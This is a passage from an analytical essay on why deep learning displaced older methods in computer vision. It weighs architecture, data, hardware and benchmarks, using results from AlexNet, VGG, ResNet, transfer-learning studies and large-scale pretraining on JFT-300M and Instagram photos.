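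The organisers also enlarged the detection training set between 2013 and 2014, and Russakovsky and colleagues report how two systems did with each version. Put side by side, the figures fill all four cells of a comparison between method and data:

| Mean average precision on the same test images (%) | 2013 training set | 2014 training set |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's 2013 system | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| R-CNN, also trained on the classification images | 31.4 | 34.5 |

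The extra images added 3.7 points to the older system and 3.1 to R-CNN, so the gains from method and data were roughly additive here, with no sign that the network benefited more from the new images. But R-CNN had already been trained on more than a million classification images, which may have reduced how much it could gain from the new ones.

Shared code made it easier to switch to convolutional networks. Krizhevsky released cuda-convnet under a licence that let anyone reuse it. Yangqing Jia, who was on Berkeley's 2013 team and on the Google team that won in 2014, wrote Caffe, a free program for building and training them. At least four of the 2014 teams built on Caffe or cited it, including Oxford, which came second in classification.

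The Computer History Museum and Google did not publish the exact code of the 2012 network until March 2025. Google had owned the code since buying DNNresearch. Hsu asked Krizhevsky about a release in 2020, but it took five years of negotiation and some work to identify the right version. Many of the programs called "AlexNet" that circulated in the meantime were reconstructions from the paper. This is evidence that the result was robust, since a fragile network would have been hard to rebuild from a nine-page description.

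Outside vision, the change was slower. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, all of whom had published at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, between 2003 and 2012. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Up to 2012, the score had almost no relation to how often others cited the new papers. From 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower and about 0.3 more papers a year. Researchers who had been more successful before 2013 changed direction more slowly.

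These correlations are weak, and the score counts any change of subject, not only moves to deep learning. Still, they suggest that the quick conversions at Oxford and Amsterdam were not typical. Researchers there entered the contest every year and presumably cared more than most about which methods won.

### Other explanations and their dates

The usual explanation for the change is better architectures and more data. Other explanations are cheap hardware, computation in general, the contest itself, or earlier success in speech recognition. Dates are a rough check on these explanations, because a factor that had been around for twenty years may have been necessary but can't by itself explain why the change came in 2012.

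| Development | Date |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks become a standard way to judge AI methods | late 1980s |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Neural networks trained on GPUs | from 2004 |
| CUDA, which lets programmers use Nvidia's GPUs for general calculation | 2006–2007 |
| Hinton's group trains a speech recognition network with CUDA | 2009 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| First ILSVRC | 2010 |
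| GTX 580, the card used for AlexNet | November 2010 |

The ImageNet dataset, its contest and the type of graphics card used to train AlexNet all appeared within about two years of each other, shortly before AlexNet. Architecture alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for AlexNet's success, but we can't separate the effect of more data from that of better hardware by timing alone.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades. Ordinary processors work through instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel, so they are very slow at the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. GPUs, which were built for graphics, do many simple calculations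 at once, and their usefulness for neural networks was a lucky accident.

Programmable GPUs were on sale for five years before AlexNet, but few people wanted them for neural networks. Understanding AI reports that downloads of Nvidia's CUDA software peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton told Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand machine learning researchers to buy its cards, and he asked for a free one, but the company refused.

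Large clusters of ordinary processors could also provide enough computation. Quoc Le and colleagues trained their 2012 network on 16,000 processor cores, and Hooker notes that another team did the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs. A large company could probably have trained AlexNet on ordinary processors, but a graduate student working in a bedroom needed GPUs.

Neural networks weren't the only models trained on GPUs. In 2011, the Amsterdam team trained its SVM on one and had a classification error of 31.0%, behind the Xerox team's 25.8%. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that older methods couldn't match neural networks' gains just by using GPUs.

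So the hardware account adds compute to the usual explanation as a third factor, but it also conflicts with that explanation by implying that neural networks won without being the better idea. Hooker acknowledges that this implication is hard to test, because nobody can observe how a rival would have done on hardware that suited it. Her best evidence is the later case of capsule networks, a proposed replacement for convolutional ones. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which makes it hard to find out how good they are.

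*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, argues more broadly that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, citing SIFT as an example of the latter. AlexNet fits this pattern well, but the argument concerns the long run and doesn't explain why vision changed in 2012 rather than 2008 or 2016.

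Sutton's argument also leaves out much of the role of data. AlexNet badly overfitted its 1.2 million training images until its designers added random patches and dropout, so more computation on the same images would not have been enough. Convolution also builds in knowledge about images, as Sutton recognises. His argument differs from the usual explanation mainly in its definition of a good architecture. For Sutton, a good architecture is one that keeps improving as computation grows, and how cleverly it is designed for images matters little.

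ImageNet supplied training images, but it was also a public test, which the phrase "more data" leaves out. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet the field might have needed many more years to accept deep learning, and perhaps still wouldn't have. He says there was a stigma around deep learning, and it took striking results on a test people understood to start changing minds.

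The result was striking to anyone who had followed the scores. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by raw error, four by the logarithm of the error, and six by 1 divided by the error. The earlier rate comes from only a few years of contests, so these figures are rough.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice of judging research by benchmarks to the 1980s, when American government funders lost patience with AI's competing schools of thought and began to ask for measured progress on practical tasks. Under a benchmark, methods are judged by their accuracy on a shared set of examples. An unfashionable method can therefore win without persuading anyone that its theory is sound, which is roughly what happened with AlexNet in 2012.

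Benchmarks had worked this way for some 25 years, though, and DanNet's wins had changed few minds. It therefore mattered that leading vision groups had already tried hard to win ILSVRC. The contest completes the account based on architecture and data by helping to explain why researchers believed the result, but not why the network scored so well.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers adopted techniques such as dropout because they raised ImageNet scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's finding that several other approaches, including SVMs, faded quickly around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward little besides accuracy, which favors deep learning because its accuracy rises reliably with scale. If they are right, neural networks were not as much better overall as the speed of the change after 2012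 suggests.

Hinton's students had their first successes with GPU-trained networks in speech recognition. In 2012, Hinton published an overview of deep networks for speech recognition with ten co-authors from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. So several large companies were already working on deep learning before AlexNet appeared.

Deep learning's success in speech recognition seems to have made little impression on vision researchers. Malik says that until the AlexNet paper, the mainstream of his field did not expect neural networks to match hand-designed features. The speech results probably mattered more to the people who built AlexNet. Hsu writes that success with images as well would suggest that deep learning was a general-purpose method. The speech results also limit how much of deep learning's rise can be credited to ImageNet. Deep learning was already gaining ground in one field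 without labelled photographs, so it would probably have spread to some extent even if AlexNet had lost.

### Who gets the credit

Li said in 2024 that neural networks, big data and GPU computing "converged for the first time" in AlexNet. DanNet had already been trained on nearly a million Chinese characters, so her claim holds only if "big data" means large numbers of everyday photographs.

Malik likewise credits "big data" and "big computation" alongside technical innovations such as the ReLU. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the story. Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", while she did. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Emily Denton and colleagues, 2021) studies the texts written around ImageNet and finds that one of the project's basic assumptions was that accumulating ever more data is valuable. AlexNet's success made this assumption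 look right but did not test it.

Scholars outside the field also stress data and computing power. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compares citations to about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It presents deep learning as the return of an old idea from cybernetics, the adaptive machine that learns from examples, made possible by massive data and more computing power. This account fits AI as a whole better than it fits computer vision, where the systems that AlexNet beat in 2012 used Fisher vectors and SVMs, which also learned from examples and were not symbolic.

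Koch and Peterson depart furthest from the usual explanation. They argue that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers. Most of the ideas were indeed decades old. But the Fisher vector teams had the same images, and Amsterdam's SVM ran on a GPU, and neither came close to AlexNet's score. If neural networks benefited uniquely from these resources, the reason must be how they were designed and trained, so Koch and Peterson's argument is about how method and resources interact.

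## Better networks trained on the same ImageNet images

Vision researchers redesigned the network several times between 2012 and 2015 but mostly kept training it on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Those years therefore come close to an experiment that varies the architecture and holds the data fixed. Lower ImageNet error isn't enough to show that the features improved, because a network may only have become better at separating ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A stricter test is transfer, which means reusing the features on another task.

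### AlexNet's features on other tasks

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, retrained AlexNet at Berkeley and froze its weights. For each image in a new dataset, they recorded the 4,096 outputs of the first fully connected layer and trained a linear SVM on them. The network replaced SIFT and the Fisher vector in the old two-part system.

On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, this system got 86.9% right with 30 training images per category. The best earlier system combined five hand-designed features and got 84.3%. A small convolutional network trained without ImageNet got 65.5%. AlexNet's features benefited from more than a million extra photographs, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't separate the network's contribution from that of its training data.

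In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues tried the same approach on more tasks, using OverFeat, a publicly available network built much like AlexNet. The results in the last column also use cropped and rotated training images and a simple rescaling of the features.

| Score (%) | Best system without a convolutional network | Frozen features | Frozen features, augmented |
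|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain features did worse than the older systems on three of the four tasks, but after augmentation they did better on all four. It was surprising that one set of features could match all the older systems, because those were specialised for their tasks and some used extra labels, such as the position of a bird's beak or wings.

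Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured which layers transfer to new categories in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B. Those layers already suit B, so any drop in accuracy in the control must come from separating them from the later layers they were trained with.

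Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from a network trained on image set A to one trained on image set B. Copying more layers lowered accuracy, but around layers 4 and 5 accuracy also dropped in the control, which copied layers from a network trained on B. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and new layers couldn't recover the match. Features too specific to A caused most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7. Transfer was also worse when A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones.

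When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning, the networks first trained on A classified B about 1.4 percentage points more accurately, on average, than controls trained for just as long. This is a rare clean measurement of the value of extra data in an AlexNet-style network. Training first on another 645,000 images from other categories helped a little, even though the network also had 645,000 images from B.

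### Deeper networks: VGG and ResNet

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the Oxford team's entry for the 2014 contest. These networks, known as VGG after the team's research group, use 3×3 kernels in nearly every convolutional layer, whereas AlexNet's first layer used 11×11 kernels. Stacking layers lets small kernels cover a large area. Each output of a second 3×3 layer depends on a 5×5 patch of the original input, and each output of a third depends on a 7×7 patch. If every layer has C kernels and takes C channels of input, three 3×3 layers need 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights, while a single 7×7 layer needs 49C². The stack also applies the ReLU three times instead of once.

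Going from 11 layers to 16 cut the top-1 error from 29.6% to 27.0%, but 19 layers did no better, at 27.3%. Changing the training recipe to vary the size of the images randomly cut the 16-layer network's error from 26.8% to 25.6%, nearly half the improvement from the five extra layers.

Simonyan and Zisserman also ran a test missing from the AlexNet paper, replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer, which covers the same area. The top-1 error rose by 7 percentage points. Going by the published layer sizes, the shallower network had slightly more weights in its convolutional layers and did about four-fifths as much arithmetic. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the rise in error, so depth itself probably helped.

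The step from AlexNet to VGG brought more computation as well as a new architecture. The 16-layer version, VGG-16, performs 15.3 billion multiplications per image, 21 times as many as AlexNet. Training it took about 17 times as much computation as training AlexNet, counting all passes through the data.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that adding layers to a network of this kind eventually makes it worse. A 34-layer "plain" network had a higher error than an 18-layer one. Overfitting was not the reason, because the deeper network's error on the training images was higher too. In principle, the deeper network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the additional layers pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution or any better one.

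Their remedy was the residual connection. A plain block of layers computes y = F(x), where x is the input and F is the block's convolutions and ReLUs. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), so the layers only have to learn how the output should differ from the input. If the block should leave its input unchanged, training can push the weights in F towards zero.

The connection also changes how the error signal travels backwards. Suppose for simplicity that x is a single number. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope of each block it passes through:

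- In a plain block the slope is F′(x). If each of 16 blocks has a slope of 0.1, the signal shrinks by a factor of 0.1¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion.
- In a residual block the slope is 1 + F′(x). If F′ is 0.1 in all 16 blocks, the signal grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁶ ≈ 4.6. If F′ is −0.1, it shrinks to 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19 of its size.

For two residual blocks with inner slopes a and b, the product of the overall slopes is (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 is the part of the signal that skips both blocks, and it stays at full strength however small a and b are. With more blocks, the product has more terms but still begins with 1. When the blocks act on lists of numbers, the slopes become matrices and the identity matrix replaces the 1. In the 2015 design, a ReLU follows each addition and blocks the signal wherever the sum is negative.

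This explains how a signal can get through a hundred layers, but it may not explain what was wrong with the plain networks. He, Zhang and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were probably not the cause. Their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a steady average and spread, and they confirmed that the gradients stayed a healthy size. Training for three times as long didn't help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

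The effect itself is clear. Residual connections add no weights and almost no arithmetic, so this is about as pure a test of architecture as the field has produced:

| Top-1 error on ImageNet (%) | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Residual connections improved accuracy by 3.5 points at 34 layers but not at 18. Their benefit depended strongly on the network's depth, so an experimenter who had tried them only on a shallow network would have dismissed them.

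The resulting networks, called ResNets, had up to 152 layers. Six of them, with their predictions averaged, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. The table compares how single networks, all trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, performed on the validation images.

| Network | Multiplications per image | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.7 billion | 40.7 | 18.2 |
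| VGG-16 | 15.3 billion | 28.1 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 billion | 22.9 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 11.3 billion | 21.4 | 5.7 |

ResNet-50 beat VGG-16 with a quarter of the arithmetic per image, so more computation can't fully explain the gains. The amount of data also seems to have limited how much adding layers could help. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, a ResNet with 1,202 layers had a test error of 7.93%, against 6.43% for one with 110 layers, although both fitted the training images about equally well. He, Zhang and colleagues blamed overfitting and thought the larger network was too big for the dataset.

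### Swapping the backbone of a detector

Researchers could easily test these networks as feature extractors in object detectors. They could replace the backbone, the part that turns the image into features, while keeping most of the detector unchanged.

The Berkeley detector R-CNN runs its backbone on about 2,000 regions of each image, and a linear SVM for each category scores the resulting features. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, report a series of results that separates several steps:

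| Detector, tested on PASCAL VOC 2007 | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model, a detector using HOG | 33.7 |
| R-CNN, AlexNet frozen after ImageNet training | 46.2 |
| R-CNN, AlexNet fine-tuned on VOC | 54.2 |
| R-CNN, VGG-16 fine-tuned on VOC | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network's weights on the new task. A further step that corrects the position of each box raises the last two scores to 58.5% and 66.0%. With or without that step, replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 added about 8 points with no new images, roughly as much as fine-tuning had. VGG-16's forward pass took about seven times as long as AlexNet's.

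Girshick and colleagues also found that frozen features taken straight from AlexNet's convolutional layers scored 44.2%, only 2 points below the best frozen result. Most of what transferred was therefore in those layers, even though they hold few of the network's weights.

He, Zhang and colleagues made the next swap, replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-101 in Faster R-CNN, a quicker successor to R-CNN. Mean average precision rose from 21.2% to 27.2% on COCO, a detection dataset with 80 categories and crowded everyday scenes, and by 3.2 points on PASCAL VOC 2007. The swap also changed how the detector processes each region, because the last stage of ResNet-101 had to take over that job from VGG-16's fully connected layers. Their attribution of the COCO gain solely to the learned features is therefore slightly too strong.

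### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to features

A few network swaps could have succeeded by chance. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 other datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The datasets covered subjects such as food, car models and textures, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images.

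A gain of one point means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%, so they worked with log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to 93.1%. They then correlated each network's ImageNet score with its average score on the 12 datasets, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight line:

- 0.99 with frozen features and a simple linear classifier;
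- 0.96 with fine-tuning;
- 0.55 when they trained each network from random weights on the new dataset alone, without ImageNet.

The last figure, which isolates the architecture from the features it learned on ImageNet, covers both small and large datasets. The correlation was only 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, but 0.86 on the larger ones. This is consistent with better architectures needing a fair amount of data to show their advantage. But a correlation measures how consistently the networks rank, not how far apart they are, and the datasets differed in more than size.

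The 0.99 correlation depended on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues had first tried networks that others had trained and released, and found hardly any correlation with frozen features. The causes were four common training choices. These were dropout, label smoothing (which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label), an extra classifier attached partway through the network, and the omission of an adjustable scale in batch normalization. Together they changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the gap between the worst and the best of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of the damage.

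So even with the same architecture and dataset, a different training recipe can make the features much worse without changing the ImageNet score. The strong correlation holds among networks trained in the same way.

The main challenge to this finding came from Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They observed that all 12 datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. They chose six others that experts had assembled for a practical purpose and fine-tuned 19 networks on them, from AlexNet to designs from 2022. For networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the table shows how many points each task gained per extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

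| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Recognising proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

AlexNet did clearly worse than its successors, but on the last four tasks the designs that came after VGG improved results little or not at all. Most networks scored above 99% on the satellite task, which left almost no room to improve. There was more room on the eye disease task, where the winner of a public competition scored 0.936 (1 is perfect agreement with the doctors). Stronger augmentation alone raised the score on that task by about 0.03, but a better ImageNet architecture didn't help. With larger and more varied training images and extra data, ResNet-50 reached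 0.896 and ResNet-152 only 0.890.

Fang and colleagues checked that their method reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which makes a flaw in their set-up less likely. They suspect the source of the images is what matters, though six datasets are too few to be sure. The choice of score also mattered for melanoma, where the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was stronger when they measured plain accuracy. The claim that better networks learn "better features" should at least be limited to images like those on the web.

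### Detectors trained without ImageNet

Another objection is that a good detector may not need features from ImageNet at all. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained Mask R-CNN, a later detector in the same family, from random weights on COCO. With a short training schedule it did worse than one pretrained on ImageNet, 36.8% against 40.3%. With three times as many steps it caught up. They then repeated the comparison with fewer COCO images, using a ResNet-50 backbone throughout:

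| COCO training images | From random weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million images raised a detector's score by nearly 7 points when it had 3,500 detection images to train on, but did not help when it had 10,000. On PASCAL VOC, which has about 15,000 training images but fewer objects in each, pretraining still added 5 points. The early successes of transfer were therefore due in good part to the small detection datasets of the time. He, Girshick and Dollár call ImageNet pretraining a "historical workaround" for the lack of target data and computing power.

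A better backbone still helped, however. On the full COCO dataset, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 added 1.4 points without ImageNet pretraining and 1.2 points with it, so the deeper network's advantage didn't depend much on pretraining.

Their experiments also suggest that architecture was not the only source of progress in detection. Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for a very long time with images of varying size, reached 35.6% on COCO. In 2015 the same type of detector had scored 21.2% with VGG-16 and 27.2% with ResNet-101. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the validation images, training sets and detector code had all changed. But better training and implementation seem to have raised the score more than switching from VGG-16 to ResNet-101 did.

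### New training for an old network

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) measured the effect of training by keeping ResNet-50 essentially as it was in 2015 and looking for the best way to train it on the same ImageNet images. Their recipes distort the images more strongly and blend pairs of them, by averaging two photographs or pasting part of one into another. The network then has to recognise both objects, each as a separate yes-or-no question. They also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

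| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes through the data | Width of training images (pixels) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 | 75.3 |
| New, short | 100 | 160 | 78.1 |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 | 79.8 |
| New, long | 600 | 224 | 80.4 |

The total gain of 5.1 points is about the same as the gain from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 in 2015. Longer training accounts for only part of it. The short recipe added 2.8 points with a little over half of the original's arithmetic, because it used smaller images.

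Wightman and colleagues note that most papers compare new architectures with older published results. Comparing a new architecture with the published 75.3% can mean attributing to it up to 5 points that came from the training recipe. Chance has a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in accuracy across 100 runs that differed only in their random numbers.

Training every network with the same recipe makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, because the best recipe depends on the architecture. ResNet-50 did best with 600 passes through the training images, while a vision transformer did better with 300. ResNet-152 scored 81.8% with the medium recipe, and 82.4% after Wightman and colleagues strengthened the protection against overfitting.

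That last result also shows that depth still mattered with the new training. ResNet-152 led ResNet-50 by 1.4 points in 2015, by 2.0 with the shared medium recipe, and by 2.6 with its own adjustments. The comparison is rough because the 2015 scores averaged ten patches per image, but better training seems to have preserved the deeper network's advantage and may have increased it.

It's less certain that the retrained ResNet-50 has better features. The longest recipe includes label smoothing, which Kornblith and colleagues found harmful to frozen features. Some of the 5-point gain may therefore help little on other tasks unless the network is fine-tuned.

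### The ranking in 2026

*Backbone Matters* (2026), a comparison of networks for labelling driving scenes, repeats the old rule that better classifiers usually transfer better, but notes that the relation isn't perfect. It has become harder to say which architecture is best. *VisionHOPE* (2026) introduces a new backbone and compares it with 11 others, all pretrained on ImageNet and placed in Mask R-CNN. It reports that the new backbone came first or tied for first on COCO at all three model sizes. Inventors of a backbone have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

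*LUMA* (2026) comes closer to one. It tests many backbones under a single recipe on segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object or category. It recommends a standard vision transformer as a solid choice, but finds that the best transformers, hybrids with convolution, and designs without attention (the transformer's way of combining information from across the image) perform similarly.

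The choice of pretraining now makes a more visible difference. *LUMA* compares 11 kinds of pretraining while holding the architecture fixed, and finds that ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts how well a network does at segmentation. For one large transformer, the versions that classified ImageNet better tended to do worse on COCO and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The version that did best on another benchmark, ADE20K, was only average at classification.

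*FROST* (2026) compares six frozen backbones in an otherwise fixed system that outlines objects in aerial and satellite images, given one labelled example. A mid-sized transformer pretrained on general photographs did best, ahead of a version with about 20 times as many parameters. Surprisingly, the same mid-sized architecture scored 14.3 points lower when pretrained on satellite images.

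## The same networks trained on many more images

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) found it odd that graphics chips had become much faster and networks much larger in five years, while the standard training set had stayed the same size. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, they asked what would happen if the training set were 10 or 100 times larger.

Labelling was one obstacle to using more images, because people had checked every image in ImageNet. The experiments in this section mostly avoid this work by taking labels from information that already accompanies a photograph online, such as its caption or hashtags. These labels are easy to collect but often wrong, so the quality of the data usually changed along with the quantity.

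### AlexNet with less data and with more

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNet on parts of ImageNet and then fine-tuned each network as a detector on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Pretraining of AlexNet | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| None (figure from earlier work) | 41.3 |
| 250 images per category | 54.6 |
| 500 images per category | 57.0 |
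| 1,000 images per category | 58.3 |
| All images, with categories merged into 127 broad ones | 55.5 |
| Only the 771 categories that don't overlap with PASCAL VOC | 57.8 |

A quarter of the images gave more than three-quarters of the benefit, and the last doubling added only 1.3 points to the detection score. (Another table in the paper lists 52.5% for 250 images per category, which would lower the first quarter's share of the benefit to about two-thirds.) As the number of images grew, accuracy on ImageNet itself rose much faster than the detection score.

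Extra images could even make a network perform worse. Huh and colleagues split the categories into two halves, one mostly objects and the other mostly living things. When they retrained only the last layer, a network pretrained on both halves did worse on each half than a network pretrained on that half alone. All these results come from AlexNet, and Huh and colleagues left open whether deeper networks would need more data.

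Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, trained AlexNet on up to 99 million photographs from Flickr. The labels were 1,000 common words from the photographs' titles, captions and hashtags. One typical caption is "plane approaching zrh", and others don't describe the picture at all. AlexNet became much better at predicting these words as the training set grew beyond a million photographs, but it stopped improving at around 50 million.

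They also trained GoogLeNet, the deeper network with which Google had won ILSVRC in 2014, and tested the frozen features of both networks on other tasks:

| Score (%) | AlexNet, ImageNet | AlexNet, Flickr | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | GoogLeNet, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 59.8 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 53.8 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| Human actions | 51.3 | 51.7 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
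| Flower species | 80.3 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 65.8 |

AlexNet did about as well on most tasks when trained on Flickr images as when trained on ImageNet, which was impressive because nobody had checked the Flickr labels. GoogLeNet did worse on every task when trained on Flickr. On PASCAL VOC, replacing AlexNet with GoogLeNet added 17.3 points after ImageNet training but only 10.8 after Flickr training, so here the newer architecture helped less with the larger dataset.

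Joulin and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet, which is deeper than AlexNet but has far fewer weights, had too little capacity for so many varied photographs. They may be right, but Flickr's labels were also much noisier than ImageNet's, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### 300 million images

Sun and colleagues had access to JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images using text and other signals from the web, links between pages, and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, some images of tortoise-shell glasses were labelled "tortoise". The categories were also uneven in size, with more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

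They trained a ResNet-101 on this dataset with 50 GPUs. After two months it had made four passes through the images, and they stopped there for lack of time, although the full schedule called for about ten. They then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet, where its top-1 accuracy was 79.2%, against 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. It also did better on four other tests:

| Score (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on JFT-300M | Pretrained on both |
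|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, COCO | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC 2012 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating people's joints, COCO | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

A dataset this large is bound to contain some of the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT-300M for 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but removing the duplicates from the tests made no significant difference to the results.

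They also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, and found that detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size:

score = a + b × log₁₀(number of images).

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds b points. The COCO validation score was 31.9% with 30 million images and 36.8% with 300 million, so b is about 5. At that rate, gaining one more point would take 1.6 times as many images, or another 180 million.

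However, the formula doesn't isolate the effect of data. Each network made four passes through its subset, so the one pretrained on 300 million images also trained for ten times as long as the one pretrained on 30 million. Training length clearly mattered, since the score with the full dataset rose from 35.0% after 1.3 passes to 36.1% after 2.6 and 36.8% after four.

ImageNet pretraining gave 34.5% on the same test, better than pretraining on 30 million JFT images. The ImageNet network made around 150 passes through its 1.2 million images, so the two networks processed broadly similar numbers of images in total. With that amount of training, having 25 times as many different photographs, but with worse labels, was no advantage. More data helped mainly because it gave the network new images to learn from during a much longer training run.

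### Did larger networks gain more?

Sun and colleagues repeated the COCO comparison with ResNets of different depths to see whether the benefit depended on the network. Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised the score by 1.87 points for ResNet-50 and by 3 points for ResNet-152.

This is evidence that depth and data interact, since both networks would have gained the same amount if the two effects simply added up. The deeper network's advantage would be even larger if the gains were measured as a share of each network's original errors, because it presumably made fewer of them.

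But a difference of about a point among three networks is weak evidence. None of the three had finished training, and all used settings that Sun and colleagues had chosen for ResNet-101. The three also share a design and differ mainly in depth, so the result suggests that larger networks gain more from data, but not that better architectures in general do.

Sun and colleagues used the same idea to explain why Joulin and colleagues had reached a plateau. They thought that small networks were the main reason, and that Flickr's narrower range of images and noisier labels may also have contributed.

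### Billions of photographs from Instagram

Stronger evidence came from Facebook a year later, when Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs (*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, 2018). They used ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, in five widths, with 43 million to 829 million weights. The middle-sized network took about 22 days to train on 336 GPUs.

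They pretrained three of the networks on between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion photographs, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their features. Accuracy again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, and it rose faster for larger networks. The increase slowed between 1 billion and 3.5 billion photographs, even on tests where accuracy was far from its ceiling.

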